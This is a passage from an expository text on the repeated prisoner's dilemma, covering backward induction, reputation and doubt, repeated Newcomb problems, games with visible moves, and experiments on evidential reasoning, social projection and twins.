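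The calculation assumes that Bill will cooperate today whatever Rose does today, so she would get 3 by defecting. It therefore requires no correlation within a round. Bill's later choices depend on Rose's because he remembers what she did. Causal and evidential decision theorists can therefore agree that she should cooperate.

Suppose Bill plays tit for tat, so he copies Rose's previous move. If she hands over her cap today, she loses 1 now and gains 2 tomorrow if there is a tomorrow. She should therefore cooperate when 2δ is at least 1, which is why the threshold is ½. Here δ has the same role as the difference between the two conditional probabilities in the game against a twin, except that Rose's act now causes the benefit.

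Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Bill is going to defect in every round, Rose should too, however likely the game is to continue. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) observe that people sometimes cooperate too little in indefinitely repeated dilemmas and sometimes cooperate when there is only one round.

### When the players know which round is the last

Now suppose Rose and Bill know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 they have no later rounds to influence, so they face a one-shot game and both defect. In round 99 they know that both will defect in round 100 whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning, called *backward induction*, leads two rational players to defect 100 times and finish with 100 each, when they could have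 had 200 each by always cooperating.

The conclusion doesn't depend on reasoning backwards. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* states that in any finite repetition, every Nash equilibrium, and even every correlated equilibrium, leads to defection in every round. The argument for Nash equilibria concerns the last round in which either player might cooperate if both follow their strategies. A player who defected in that round instead of cooperating would gain 1 and lose nothing later, because the other player was already going to defect in every remaining round.

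Backward induction adds a claim about rounds that the players never reach. A Nash equilibrium may include a plan to cooperate if the other player does something that never happens, since the plan is never carried out. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, requires the players' strategies to be best replies to each other from every point in the game, including points that neither expects to reach. Under this concept, the players must defect in every round, whatever has happened before.

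In practice, people cooperate about as much in long games of known length as in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments at about the same time as Flood and Dresher and found that even people with some instruction didn't follow the backward argument.

### What the players would believe after a surprise

The argument assumes more about the players' beliefs in round 99 than in round 100. If Rose treats Bill's choice as independent of hers, she can defect in round 100 without any opinion about him. But in round 99 she must also be sure that cooperating would not lead him to cooperate in round 100. She can be sure of this if she knows that he will be rational in round 100 whatever she does.

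If the two players have somehow cooperated for 98 rounds, the argument still requires each to remain certain that the other will defect in the last two. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz and others find this unrealistic.

A defender of the argument can reply that rational players would never have cooperated for 98 rounds. The question is then what Bill would believe about Rose in the counterfactual case where she does something he is sure she won't do. A similar question arose for a single round in Bonanno's models of belief, and here too the rules of belief revision leave the answer open. Bill might treat her cooperation as a slip, like pressing the wrong button, with no bearing on her later choices. The backward induction argument would then still hold. Or he might conclude that she is a different kind of player than he thought, perhaps one who returns cooperation. He would then have a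 reason to cooperate himself, at least until near the end.

Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome. His theorem covers games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves, such as a repeated version of Hume's farmers' game. Spohn calls its assumption *resilient* rationality, because players must believe that the others would still choose rationally after any departure from the expected play. Aumann granted that people rarely meet this condition.

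Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden argued in 1989 that players who believe in one another's rationality, and know that they all do, may lose this belief if one of them acts unexpectedly. If Rose cooperated in the first round, Bill might no longer believe that she was rational, so she can't use his present belief to work out how he would respond. Stalnaker made the related point in 1996 that Rose may be certain that Bill is rational and yet be disposed to give up that belief if he acted unexpectedly, and that her present certainty doesn't determine what she would believe instead.

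These critics can accept Aumann's proof as showing that his conclusion follows from resilient rationality, but deny that ordinary common belief in rationality amounts to resilient rationality. The disagreement resembles the one about a single round, where the standard argument assumed that Bill's choice would stay the same if Rose's changed. Backward induction assumes that his later choices would stay the same even after he learned something surprising about her.

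Some philosophers have drawn the stronger conclusion that the standard assumptions may be self-defeating, a possibility Skyrms and Bicchieri discuss. If Rose can make Bill doubt her rationality by cooperating, and his doubt would lead him to cooperate for most of the game, then the assumptions seem to imply both that she should always defect and that she would do better if she didn't.

### How a small doubt sustains cooperation

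The players may also have doubts from the start. Suppose Rose thinks there is a probability *p* that Bill plays tit for tat, and that otherwise he always defects. They will play *n* rounds. She could always defect, or she could cooperate in the first round, copy his previous move after that, and defect in the last round whatever he has done. Her total payoffs are:

| | Bill plays tit for tat | Bill always defects |
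|---|---|---|
| Rose cooperates first | 2*n* + 1 | *n* − 1 |
| Rose always defects | *n* + 2 | *n* |

She gains *n* − 1 by cooperating first if Bill plays tit for tat and loses 1 if he doesn't. Cooperating first is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/*n*. In a two-round game, she would have to think he is more likely than not to play tit for tat, but in a 100-round game a probability of just over 1 per cent is enough.

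Suppose Bill is an ordinary rational player but knows Rose suspects he may be playing tit for tat. If he defects early, he reveals that he isn't, and she will defect for the rest of the game. If he behaves as a tit-for-tat player would, she has reason to keep cooperating. So he builds a false reputation for playing tit for tat and gives it up only near the end.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, developed this idea into an equilibrium theory. They showed that uncertainty about one or both players' options, motives or behaviour can explain cooperation in games of known length. In their tit-for-tat version, the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on the size of the doubt, not the length of the game. Two players with the same small doubt will therefore cooperate for most of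 a long enough game. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory experimentally and reported that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

Nobody has to be a tit-for-tat player. Rose can even be certain that Bill is rational, as long as she thinks he may suspect that she isn't sure. Slight uncertainty about the length of the game can also be enough. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds allows equilibria that come close to any feasible outcome in which every player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves.

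Game theorists have also tried relaxing the demands on the players' reasoning. If both play grim trigger for 100 rounds, they get 200 each, and either could gain at most 1 more, by defecting in the last round. Players who don't care about a difference of half a per cent have no reason to change strategy. Alternatively, the players may be simple machines with too little memory to count to 100, so they can't plan to defect in the last round. Nash anticipated both ideas in his comments on the experiment.

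### Why Spohn returned to the single round

Spohn is not satisfied with explanations that rely on doubt or error. He accepts that people have to take each other's irrationality into account, but thinks this shouldn't be the only way for repeated cooperation to be rational. In his view, if cooperation is rational for reasonable people with some doubts, it should be even more rational for players who are certain of each other's rationality. He also regards backward induction as valid under the right conditions, so he can't reject its conclusion by faulting its logic.

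In an earlier attempt, Spohn had left the analysis of the single round unchanged and looked for a correlation between the players' acts in later rounds. Backward induction seemed to defeat this too. Rose could expect a correlation in round 2 only because of what she and Bill would then expect about round 3, and so on until the last round, which has no later round to form expectations about. Spohn proposed that a player who foresees this problem should change her preferences, so that she values later acts of cooperation as highly as she would if the correlation were real.

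That proposal has the same weakness as the appeal to altruism, because it changes the game Rose is playing. Spohn withdrew the proposal in 2003 for a different reason, saying he no longer saw how to work it out.

Spohn concluded that he had to revise the theory of the single round. Backward induction starts from the claim that rational players defect in the last round. That claim no longer holds if mutual cooperation can be rational in a one-shot game, as it is in a dependency equilibrium. Spohn adds that repetition makes the players' rationality easier to observe. By his standard, a player who defects shows that he is less than fully rational, and the other player will then expect less cooperation from him. Spohn acknowledges that this is far from a worked-out theory of the repeated game.

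Much of Spohn's argument about repeated dilemmas still depends on his argument about a single round, which causal decision theorists reject. But even they may have reason to cooperate with someone who accepts it. Suppose Rose thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that Bill agrees with Spohn and will cooperate for as long as she does. In a 100-round game, her position is then much the same as if she suspected him of playing tit for tat. She can cooperate for most of the game while believing that Spohn's theory is wrong.

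### Meeting the same twin or predictor again

Players who respond to each other's past behaviour can match each other's choices as closely as twins would. If Rose and Bill both play grim trigger, for example, they will make the same choice in every round. But once Rose knows the history of the game, her choice today gives her no further evidence about Bill's, because the history screens off one choice from the other, as a shared teacher did in the one-shot game. A long record of matching choices is therefore weak evidence for the kind of dependence that an evidential decision theorist needs.

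Roy Sorensen examined repeated versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma in 1985. He used the term *mirror principle* for the assumption in Davis's symmetry argument that two rational agents with the same evidence and preferences will make the same choice, unless they choose at random. If Rose is certain that this principle holds for her and Bill in each of 100 rounds, an evidential decision theorist will recommend cooperating throughout, for a total of 200. A causal decision theorist can accept the principle and still recommend defecting throughout, because backward induction gives Rose no reason to cooperate and the mirror principle implies only that Bill will defect too.

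The two kinds of dependence can also occur together. Suppose that in each round there is a 30 per cent chance that Bill decides exactly as Rose does, as a twin would, and that otherwise he copies her previous move. If her choice in this round carries no further information about later rounds, an evidential decision theorist will count a loss of 1 from cooperating, but also a gain of 0.6 in this round and 1.4δ in the next. She will therefore cooperate if δ is at least about 0.29. A causal decision theorist will count the same loss but only the gain in the next round, so she will cooperate if δ is at least about 0.71. The two disagree only when δ lies between these values.

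Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, uses repetition to explain why people disagree about Newcomb's problem. He starts from Lewis's claim that it is a prisoner's dilemma in which taking one box corresponds to cooperating. A player should then take both boxes if the game is played once, and one box if it is repeated indefinitely. According to Schmidt-Petri, Nozick's description doesn't specify whether the game is repeated, so taking both boxes looks right to people who imagine a single game, and taking one looks right to people who imagine an indefinitely repeated one. He also thinks the predictor needs no special powers, because the game is symmetric and two players who want the highest payoff will therefore behave alike in either version.

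The numbers make his explanation more plausible. Suppose the predictor assumes that a player will do what she did last time. If she takes only one box today, she gives up a thousand dollars and causes the predictor to put a million in the opaque box next time. She should do this if the chance of a next time is at least one in a thousand. So even a faint sense that the situation might recur could make taking one box seem sensible, for reasons that a causal decision theorist can accept.

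The argument is a less effective answer to committed one-boxers, though, because many of them would still take one box if they were certain of never meeting the predictor again. In the usual story, the predictor's record comes from games with other people, and each chooser plays only once.

Spohn, unlike Schmidt-Petri, now favours taking one box even when the game isn't repeated. He used to think that if the game is repeated a known number of times, backward induction requires the player to take both boxes every time, and that a predictor with the right theory would expect this. He now thinks that she should take one box in the last round and, by the same induction, in every earlier round.

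### Seeing the other player's move

In the usual repeated game, the players choose simultaneously in each round and learn the result afterwards. But people and animals can often see what a partner is doing before they have finished choosing. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* (Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when this is possible.

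They call a game *transparent* if a player may see the partner's current *move* before choosing, whereas the transparent players of earlier sections had visible intentions or dispositions. In each round, Rose sees Bill's move before choosing, he sees hers, or neither sees the other's. If they are equally fast on average, each has the same probability *s* of seeing the other's move. The value of *s* ranges from 0, when they always choose simultaneously, to ½, when every round has a first mover who is equally likely to be Rose or Bill.

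In a single round, visibility doesn't produce cooperation, because a player who sees the other's move is in the same position as Hume's second farmer. At a Nash equilibrium, a player may plan to return cooperation some of the time, but only because nobody ever cooperates first. In the running game with an *s* of ½, Bill can plan to return cooperation at most half the time. If he returned it more often, Rose would gain by cooperating when she moved first, and he would then gain by exploiting her.

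Unakafov and colleagues simulated the evolution of a very large population playing repeated games. Each strategy consisted of 12 probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of the previous round's four possible results with what the player could see of the other's current move: nothing, cooperation or defection. Strategies with above-average payoffs spread, and new ones appeared at random. The researchers ran the simulation 80 times for each value of *s*, with a billion generations in each run. The payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited.

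The table gives the average share of the population, in per cent, that used each of the main strategies:

| Chance of seeing the partner's move | Win–stay, lose–shift, including generous versions | Generous tit for tat | Leader-Follower | Short-lived strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.9 | 36.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 80.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18.9 |
| 0.3 | 78.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| 0.4 | 28.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 59.8 |
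| 0.5 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 17.8 | 66.7 |

A *win–stay, lose–shift* player repeats her last move if it earned 3 or 5 and usually changes it if it earned 0 or 1. Two such players can recover from a mistake, because mutual defection leads both back to cooperation. *Generous tit for tat* always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. It did well when moves were hidden, but almost disappeared once players had even a 10 per cent chance of seeing their partner's move.

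When the chance reached 0.4, cooperation became rarer and took longer to develop. At 0.5, two-thirds of the population used strategies that soon gave way to others. The most common of the lasting strategies was *Leader-Follower*, in which the first player to move defects and the second sees this and cooperates. Two equally fast players take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 each, less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

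One reason for the decline is a treacherous form of win–stay, lose–shift, which follows the usual rule when the partner's move is hidden but defects whenever it is visible. It does better than the honest form at any visibility above zero. It can displace the honest form, but it is too weak against other strategies to last, and Leader-Follower quickly replaces it. When the reward for mutual cooperation was above about 3.2, cooperative strategies won at every level of visibility, though greater visibility still reduced cooperation somewhat.

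Visibility had the opposite effect in a coordination game. Two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. They do best if one insists and the other gives way. Under the Leader-Follower strategy, the faster player insists and the slower one gives way. This strategy was absent when moves were hidden, made up about 75 per cent of the population when the chance of seeing a move was 0.4, and took over completely at 0.5. *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies* cites a study in which macaques and capuchins also coordinated better when they could see each other's choices, although the untrained macaques in its own experiment didn't learn to take turns.

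The games differ in what a player wants to do after seeing the partner's move. A player who sees her friend heading for the Bach concert wants to go there too, which suits them both, whereas one who sees her partner handing over a cap would rather keep her own.

Visible moves needn't undermine cooperation between players who punish defection. Suppose Rose and Bill both play grim trigger in the running game, and she sees him hand over his cap. If she defects, she gets 3 today instead of 2 but loses 1 in every later round, so she should still cooperate if δ is at least ½. This is the same threshold as when players can't see each other's moves. If she moves first and knows that he will see her move, she gains nothing by defecting, because he would defect at once. The decline in the simulations comes from how strategies with a memory of one round compete and replace one another, and it may not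 occur among players who remember more.

Seeing a player's disposition helps cooperation more than seeing her act. Once Bill has seen Rose hand over her cap, he can keep his own without losing hers. If he instead sees that she is a constrained maximizer, or reads her program and finds that it cooperates only with cooperators, he learns how her choice depends on his. He can then get her cap only by being the kind of player who gives up his own.

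## What people do when they expect the other to choose alike

If Rose cooperates because she expects Bill to choose as she does, she should lose interest in cooperating once she learns what he has chosen. Her own choice is then no longer evidence about his, and defecting gains her 1 either way. Experimenters can look for this reasoning by telling only some players what the other player has chosen.

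### Cooperating only in ignorance

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported the best-known comparison in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Eighty Princeton students played a long series of computer games for money, against a different opponent each time. Several of the games were prisoner's dilemmas, and each of these appeared three times: once when the student was told nothing about the opponent's choice, once when told that the opponent had defected, and once when told that the opponent had cooperated.

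The students cooperated 3 per cent of the time when they knew that the opponent had defected and 16 per cent when they knew that the opponent had cooperated. When they did not know the opponent's choice, they cooperated 37 per cent of the time. In about a quarter of the sets of three versions, the same student defected in both versions where the opponent's choice was known and cooperated in the one where it was not.

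This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*: someone who would prefer an option whether she learned that an event had happened or that it hadn't should also prefer it without knowing. Players who followed the principle would cooperate at a rate between 3 and 16 per cent when they didn't know their opponent's choice. Altruism doesn't explain the cooperation above that range, since a player who cares about her opponent still cares after learning what the opponent did.

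Evidential reasoning does explain it. In one of the games, mutual cooperation was worth 75 points, mutual defection 30, exploiting a cooperator 85 and being exploited 25. An evidential reasoner would cooperate there if she thought her opponent was more than 57 per cent likely to match her choice, much less than the 75 per cent required in the running game.

Rachel Croson (1999), Shu Li and John Taplin (2002), and Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues (2006) ran similar comparisons. The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative:

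| | Told that the other defected | Told that the other cooperated | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3 | 16 | 37 |
| Croson | 33 | 68 | 70 |
| Li and Taplin | 17 | 34 | 40 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9 | 16 | 34 |

Cooperation was highest in all four experiments when players did not know the other's choice, but in two of them it was only 2 and 6 percentage points higher than among players who knew that the other had cooperated. Differences that small are weak evidence. Most of Croson's players also cooperated when they knew that the other had, which neither dominance nor evidential reasoning recommends, so many of them must have cared about something besides their own payoff.

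### Other explanations of the same pattern

Tversky and Shafir had a different explanation, which doesn't involve the other player. According to *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, people may have one reason to choose an option if an event happens and another reason to choose it if it doesn't, and so have no clear reason until they know the outcome. Rose defects against a cooperator to get more, and against a defector to protect herself. If she doesn't know which she is facing, neither reason comes readily to mind, and she may cooperate because mutual cooperation is attractive.

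They found a similar pattern with a gamble that offered an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. After one round, 69 per cent of people who had won wanted to play again, as did 59 per cent of those who had lost, but only 36 per cent of those who didn't yet know the result. Nobody supposes that a coin thinks like the person betting on it, so evidential reasoning can't be the explanation here. (Anton Kühberger and colleagues failed to reproduce this result in 2001.)

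Shafir and Tversky thought that people sometimes act as if their choice could influence the other player's, even though they would deny believing it. They called this quasi-magical thinking and also saw it in Newcomb's problem. When they offered students a version with $20 in one box and either $250 or nothing in the other, about two-thirds took only the uncertain box.

A third account, given by Busemeyer and Pothos in *Social projection and a quantum approach for behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaces ordinary probability theory with the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. In ordinary probability theory, the chance that an uninformed player defects is an average of her chances of defecting when she knows the other has defected and when she knows the other has cooperated, so it must lie between them. In quantum probability, the two possibilities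 can interfere with each other, and the result can fall outside that range. The approach fits the data, but it is close to a restatement of the evidential account, because in these models an undecided player's belief about the other tends to drift towards her own intended act.

Capraro and Halpern's translucent players would also cooperate more when they don't know the other player's choice. The comparison is therefore consistent with at least three explanations. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary what players believe about the link between the two choices.

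### Does it matter where the correlation comes from?

In *Causality in Solving Economic Problems*, Robinson, Sloman and colleagues (2010) did this with hypothetical business decisions. About 110 students at the Georgia Institute of Technology read six scenarios, including one about a bank deciding whether to buy dollars or euros. In that scenario, mutual cooperation was worth $1 billion to each side and mutual defection $100 million. A lone defector made $1.2 billion and the other side $50 million. Every scenario stated that the competitor's past decisions had matched the participant's 90 per cent of the time.

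The scenarios differed in their explanation. In some, the competitor had waited for the participant's decision and then responded to it. In others, the two had decided independently from the same economic data. The rest included no explanation.

If the competitor is 90 per cent likely to make the same choice, cooperating in the currency scenario has a conditional expected value of $905 million and defecting has one of $210 million. An evidential decision theorist who took the 90 per cent figure at face value would cooperate whatever explained the match. A causal decision theorist would cooperate if the competitor was going to respond to their choice, but not if the competitor had merely read the same data.

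Participants cooperated 49 per cent of the time when the competitor responded to them, 36 per cent when both relied on the same data, and 34 per cent when they read no explanation. The causal story therefore made a modest difference, in the direction a causal decision theorist would hope. Only about half cooperated even in the version where causal and evidential decision theory both recommend it, which suggests that many participants weren't comparing expected payoffs of either kind. The 36 per cent who cooperated when both relied on the same data may include some evidential reasoners and some people who just like cooperating.

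Participants' written reasons separated cooperators from defectors more sharply. In the unexplained scenarios, around nine in ten of those who wrote about influencing the competitor had cooperated, compared with roughly one in eight of those who wrote about shared circumstances. But participants wrote these reasons after choosing, so those who cooperated may have come up with a justification afterward.

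Robinson and colleagues found no significant difference in cooperation between people told that the other player was choosing at the same time and people told that the other player would choose later. In 1998, Michael Morris and colleagues had found that people cooperated more when the other player would choose later, as though an earlier choice might affect a later one.

### Projection before and after the choice

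Psychologists call it *social projection* when people predict others from their own attitudes and intentions. Krueger (2008) says it depends on social distance. Most people strongly expect members of their own group to act as they do, but have little expectation either way about outsiders. Acevedo and Krueger connect this habit with Jeffrey's theory of conditional expected utility in *Evidential Reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2005) and several other papers. If Rose projects strongly enough, she will expect Bill to cooperate if she does and to defect if she doesn't, so cooperating will look like the better choice.

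Some projection is reasonable. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that a person's own choice is evidence of what people choose, and that someone with no other evidence should take it seriously. Suppose Rose considers every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Bill cooperates is then 2/3 if she cooperates and 1/3 if she defects.

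A difference of 1/3 isn't enough for her to cooperate in the running game. It would be enough in Shafir and Tversky's game, where she would expect about 58 points from cooperating and 48 from defecting. But the difference shrinks quickly as she learns about other people. If she has watched ten strangers play and five of them cooperated, the two probabilities are 7/13 and 6/13, and she learns almost nothing from her own choice. People can therefore reasonably project most from their own choice when they know least about everyone else.

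Projection can also come too late to influence a choice. In an experiment reported in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), students played a prisoner's dilemma and then guessed what their partners had done. The guess matched the guesser's own choice in 177 of 204 cases, or 87 per cent.

That figure is striking, but it could arise without anyone reasoning evidentially. A student who has just defected may prefer to think that her partner did too, because then she hasn't exploited him. Or the expectation may have come first, and a student who thought her partner would cooperate did so in return. In that case her belief about him was fixed before she chose, and she never supposed that it would have been different if she had defected. For projection to guide a choice, Rose must hold two expectations about Bill while she is still undecided,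 one for each of her options, and the difference between them must affect what she chooses.

*Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma* comes closer to testing this. It reports that people who project their own attitudes onto others are more likely to cooperate. If projection only followed the choice, strong projectors would cooperate no more than anyone else, and those who defected would just be surer that others had defected too. In the same experiments, people regarded cooperators as more moral than defectors, and cooperators saw themselves this way. This gives players another motive to cooperate, but projection contributed separately from it. The finding is still a correlation between projection and cooperation, and people who are warm towards strangers may both cooperate more and assume that others resemble them.

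### Fischer's similarity threshold

The psychologist Ilan Fischer turned the evidential calculation into a theory of behaviour, which he calls *subjective expected relative similarity*. Each player forms an impression of how similar the other is, expressed as a probability that the two will choose alike, and cooperates if it exceeds

(T − S) / (T − S + R − P).

This is the threshold derived earlier for an evidential decision theorist playing a twin, and in the running game it is ¾. The impression of similarity is subjective, so Rose can think Bill is very similar to her while he thinks she is nothing like him. Fischer means the theory both to describe what people do and to advise them on what they should do.

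The theory makes two predictions. People should cooperate more when they think that the other player resembles them, and more when the payoffs lower the threshold. Fischer tested both on 215 undergraduates, by inducing an impression of high or low similarity and using games with thresholds of 0.63 and 0.8. These are the percentages who cooperated:

| | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
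| Threshold 0.63 | 33 | 59 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 25 | 34 |

Both effects are in the direction the theory predicts. In another test of the theory, similarity raised cooperation from 67 to 80 per cent at the lower threshold and from 40 to 70 per cent at the higher one. It made more difference at the higher threshold in this test, but at the lower one in the first. This is consistent with the theory, because the size of the effect depends on how many people's impressions cross the threshold. But unless the experimenter measures those impressions first, the theory predicts little beyond the direction of the effect.

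The more serious difficulty is that people also tend to like and trust those who resemble them, and someone who cares more about her partner has more reason to cooperate whether or not she thinks their choices are linked. The effect of the payoffs does not separate the theories either, since altruists and translucent players also cooperate more when mutual cooperation is worth more. A cleaner test would induce the same similarity in all the players, then tell half of them what their partners had chosen before they choose themselves. Similarity should stop mattering for the players who already know if it works by making a player's own choice evidence of her partner's, but it should still matter for them if it works through liking.

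Fischer's formula also assumes that the other player is equally likely to match either choice, which Rose may have reason to doubt.

### Can people read a partner's intentions?

The experiments so far concern similarity between players. Correlation can also arise because one player is good at judging the other, and Gauthier's argument and Frank's theory of emotional signals both require this. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this ability in 1993. Ninety-nine students who hadn't met before talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. They could make promises, but nobody could enforce them. Each student then privately chose how to play with each of the other two and predicted what each would do. The payoffs, in dollars, were the same as in the running game.

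The students cooperated about 74 per cent of the time. Their predictions that a partner would cooperate were right 81 per cent of the time, and their predictions that a partner would defect were right 57 per cent of the time. Their accuracy in predicting defection is more impressive, because only 26 per cent of choices were defections.

These figures imply that partners expected cooperation from 89 per cent of the cooperators and about 60 per cent of the defectors. If everyone had treated others as they predicted others would treat them, a cooperator would have had an expected payoff of 1.78 and a defector 2.19. Cooperation would not have been worthwhile, because in this game it needs a gap of 50 percentage points between the two rates, and the gap was only 29.

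Later research suggests that the gap is usually smaller. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three new experiments and combined the results with those from Frank, Gilovich and Regan's experiment and two others, for a total of about 700 players and nearly 1,400 predictions. They measured accuracy with an *odds ratio*, which is the odds that a partner predicts cooperation from a cooperator divided by the odds that a partner predicts it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions are no better than chance. The combined estimate was 2.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57).

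So people do better than chance, even when defectors have every reason to look friendly. To see what this means for Rose, we can convert the odds ratio into a gap between percentages. The largest gap that an odds ratio θ can produce is

(√θ − 1) / (√θ + 1),

which is about 0.19 when θ is 2.19 and 0.31 at the top of the interval. A gap of ½ requires an odds ratio of at least 9. Perhaps the estimate is a little low, since Sparks and colleagues left out players who openly promised to defect, whom their partners always predicted correctly. Even so, visibility of this sort could make cooperation pay only where the benefit to the other player is something like five times the cost, not twice.

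Accuracy also varied across the three new experiments. One found none, and the other two found odds ratios of 2.19 and 4. The experiment that found none used the largest groups, so its players may have had less chance to get to know each other. Players generally expected more cooperation than they got.

Manson and colleagues removed the warning that a game would follow. Their 105 students chatted for ten minutes in groups of three, then played for three times the running game's payoffs. They cooperated 66 per cent of the time, and 109 of their 206 guesses about how partners had treated them were right, compared with about 108 expected by chance. Defectors had no reason to put on an act during the chat, which should have made them easier to spot, but nobody was looking for signs or asking for promises either. Some of the accuracy in the earlier experiments may therefore come from what people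 say about the game they are about to play, rather than from their faces revealing their intentions.

More than 90 per cent of the students treated both partners the same way, as people with a settled disposition would, so there was something to detect, but their partners couldn't see it. With the guessers' own choices taken into account, they even expected more cooperation from people who scored higher on a test of callousness and manipulation. Watching from outside seems to help only slightly. People who saw a video of the conversation before hearing about the game got 228 guesses right out of 409, against about 210 expected by chance. Karolina Sylwester and colleagues found in 2012 that observers could predict players' choices from clips of one to five seconds but not from clips of a minute or two, which is odd if longer acquaintance reveals character.

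### Games between real twins

Real twins seem ideal for testing the argument about twins. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma. The identical twins cooperated more often and for longer. Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, studied 55 pairs of twins aged seven to nine in Singapore and also found differences between identical and fraternal pairs.

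Neither result shows that twins cooperate because they expect their twin to choose as they do. Segal and Hershberger's twins played repeated rounds, and players who will meet again have the ordinary reasons for cooperating. Identical twins are also more closely related than fraternal twins. By Hamilton's rule, cooperation in the running game is just at the threshold for full siblings, such as fraternal twins, and well above it for identical twins. If evolution has made people care about relatives in proportion to their relatedness, identical twins will cooperate more even if they never think about being alike. Segal and Hershberger interpreted their findings in evolutionary terms, and looked at the twins' social closeness and similarity in IQ as possible routes from shared genes to cooperation.

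Whether twins match each other is a separate question from whether they cooperate. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* addresses the first question by comparing the answers children give for themselves with those they give when trying to match their sibling. The "virtual twins" are unrelated children of the same age who grow up in one family, so including them can help separate the effects of genes from those of a shared home. But a child trying to match her sibling wants their answers to agree, whereas Rose would be happy to keep her cap while Bill gives up his.

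An experimenter looking for twin reasoning would have twins play once and tell some of them what their twin had already done. A twin who cooperates out of affection would still cooperate after learning that the other had, but one who cooperates because her choice is evidence of the other's would defect.

### What the choices leave open

People can cooperate for different reasons that the game's payoffs don't separate. Schneider and Shields (2022) point out that in the usual symmetric game, people who want the largest total payoff, people who want to help whoever ends up worst off and people who dislike inequality all have reason to cooperate. They ran an experiment to find out which of these altruistic preferences best explains cooperation. Experiments also need to separate players' beliefs, and it would help to ask players, before they choose, how likely the other is to cooperate if they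 cooperate and how likely if they defect. Few experiments on the prisoner's dilemma ask both questions, and a single question about what the other will do can't reveal whether a player thinks the other's choice depends on hers.

Evidential reasoners should also sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose Rose thinks that Bill will match her choice with probability 0.9, and she can find out what he has done before she acts. She knows that if she finds out, she will defect whatever she learns, and given that she defects she expects 1.2. If she stays ignorant, she can cooperate and expect 1.8. She should therefore pay up to 0.6 to stay ignorant, provided that finding out wouldn't itself weaken the link between their choices. An altruist has no such reason to avoid finding out, and neither does someone who merely finds it hard to think through both possibilities. Paying to stay ignorant would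 therefore be much better evidence of evidential reasoning than cooperating while ignorant.

If an experiment of this kind showed that most cooperators reason exactly as Fischer describes, a causal decision theorist would conclude that most cooperators make the same mistake. An evidential decision theorist would ask whether their beliefs were reasonable. Between anonymous strangers they often wouldn't be, because a player who knows how people usually behave in these games learns very little about her opponent from her own choice. The student who defects after learning her opponent's choice does what both theories recommend but may have used neither, so her defection is also poor evidence for either theory.

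John Nash made a similar point about the first prisoner's dilemma experiment, the hundred rounds Flood and Dresher ran in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that the players' failure to defect throughout a long game did not show that defecting in a single round would be irrational. The players had a reason to cooperate because more rounds were to come, and that reason disappears when there is only one round.
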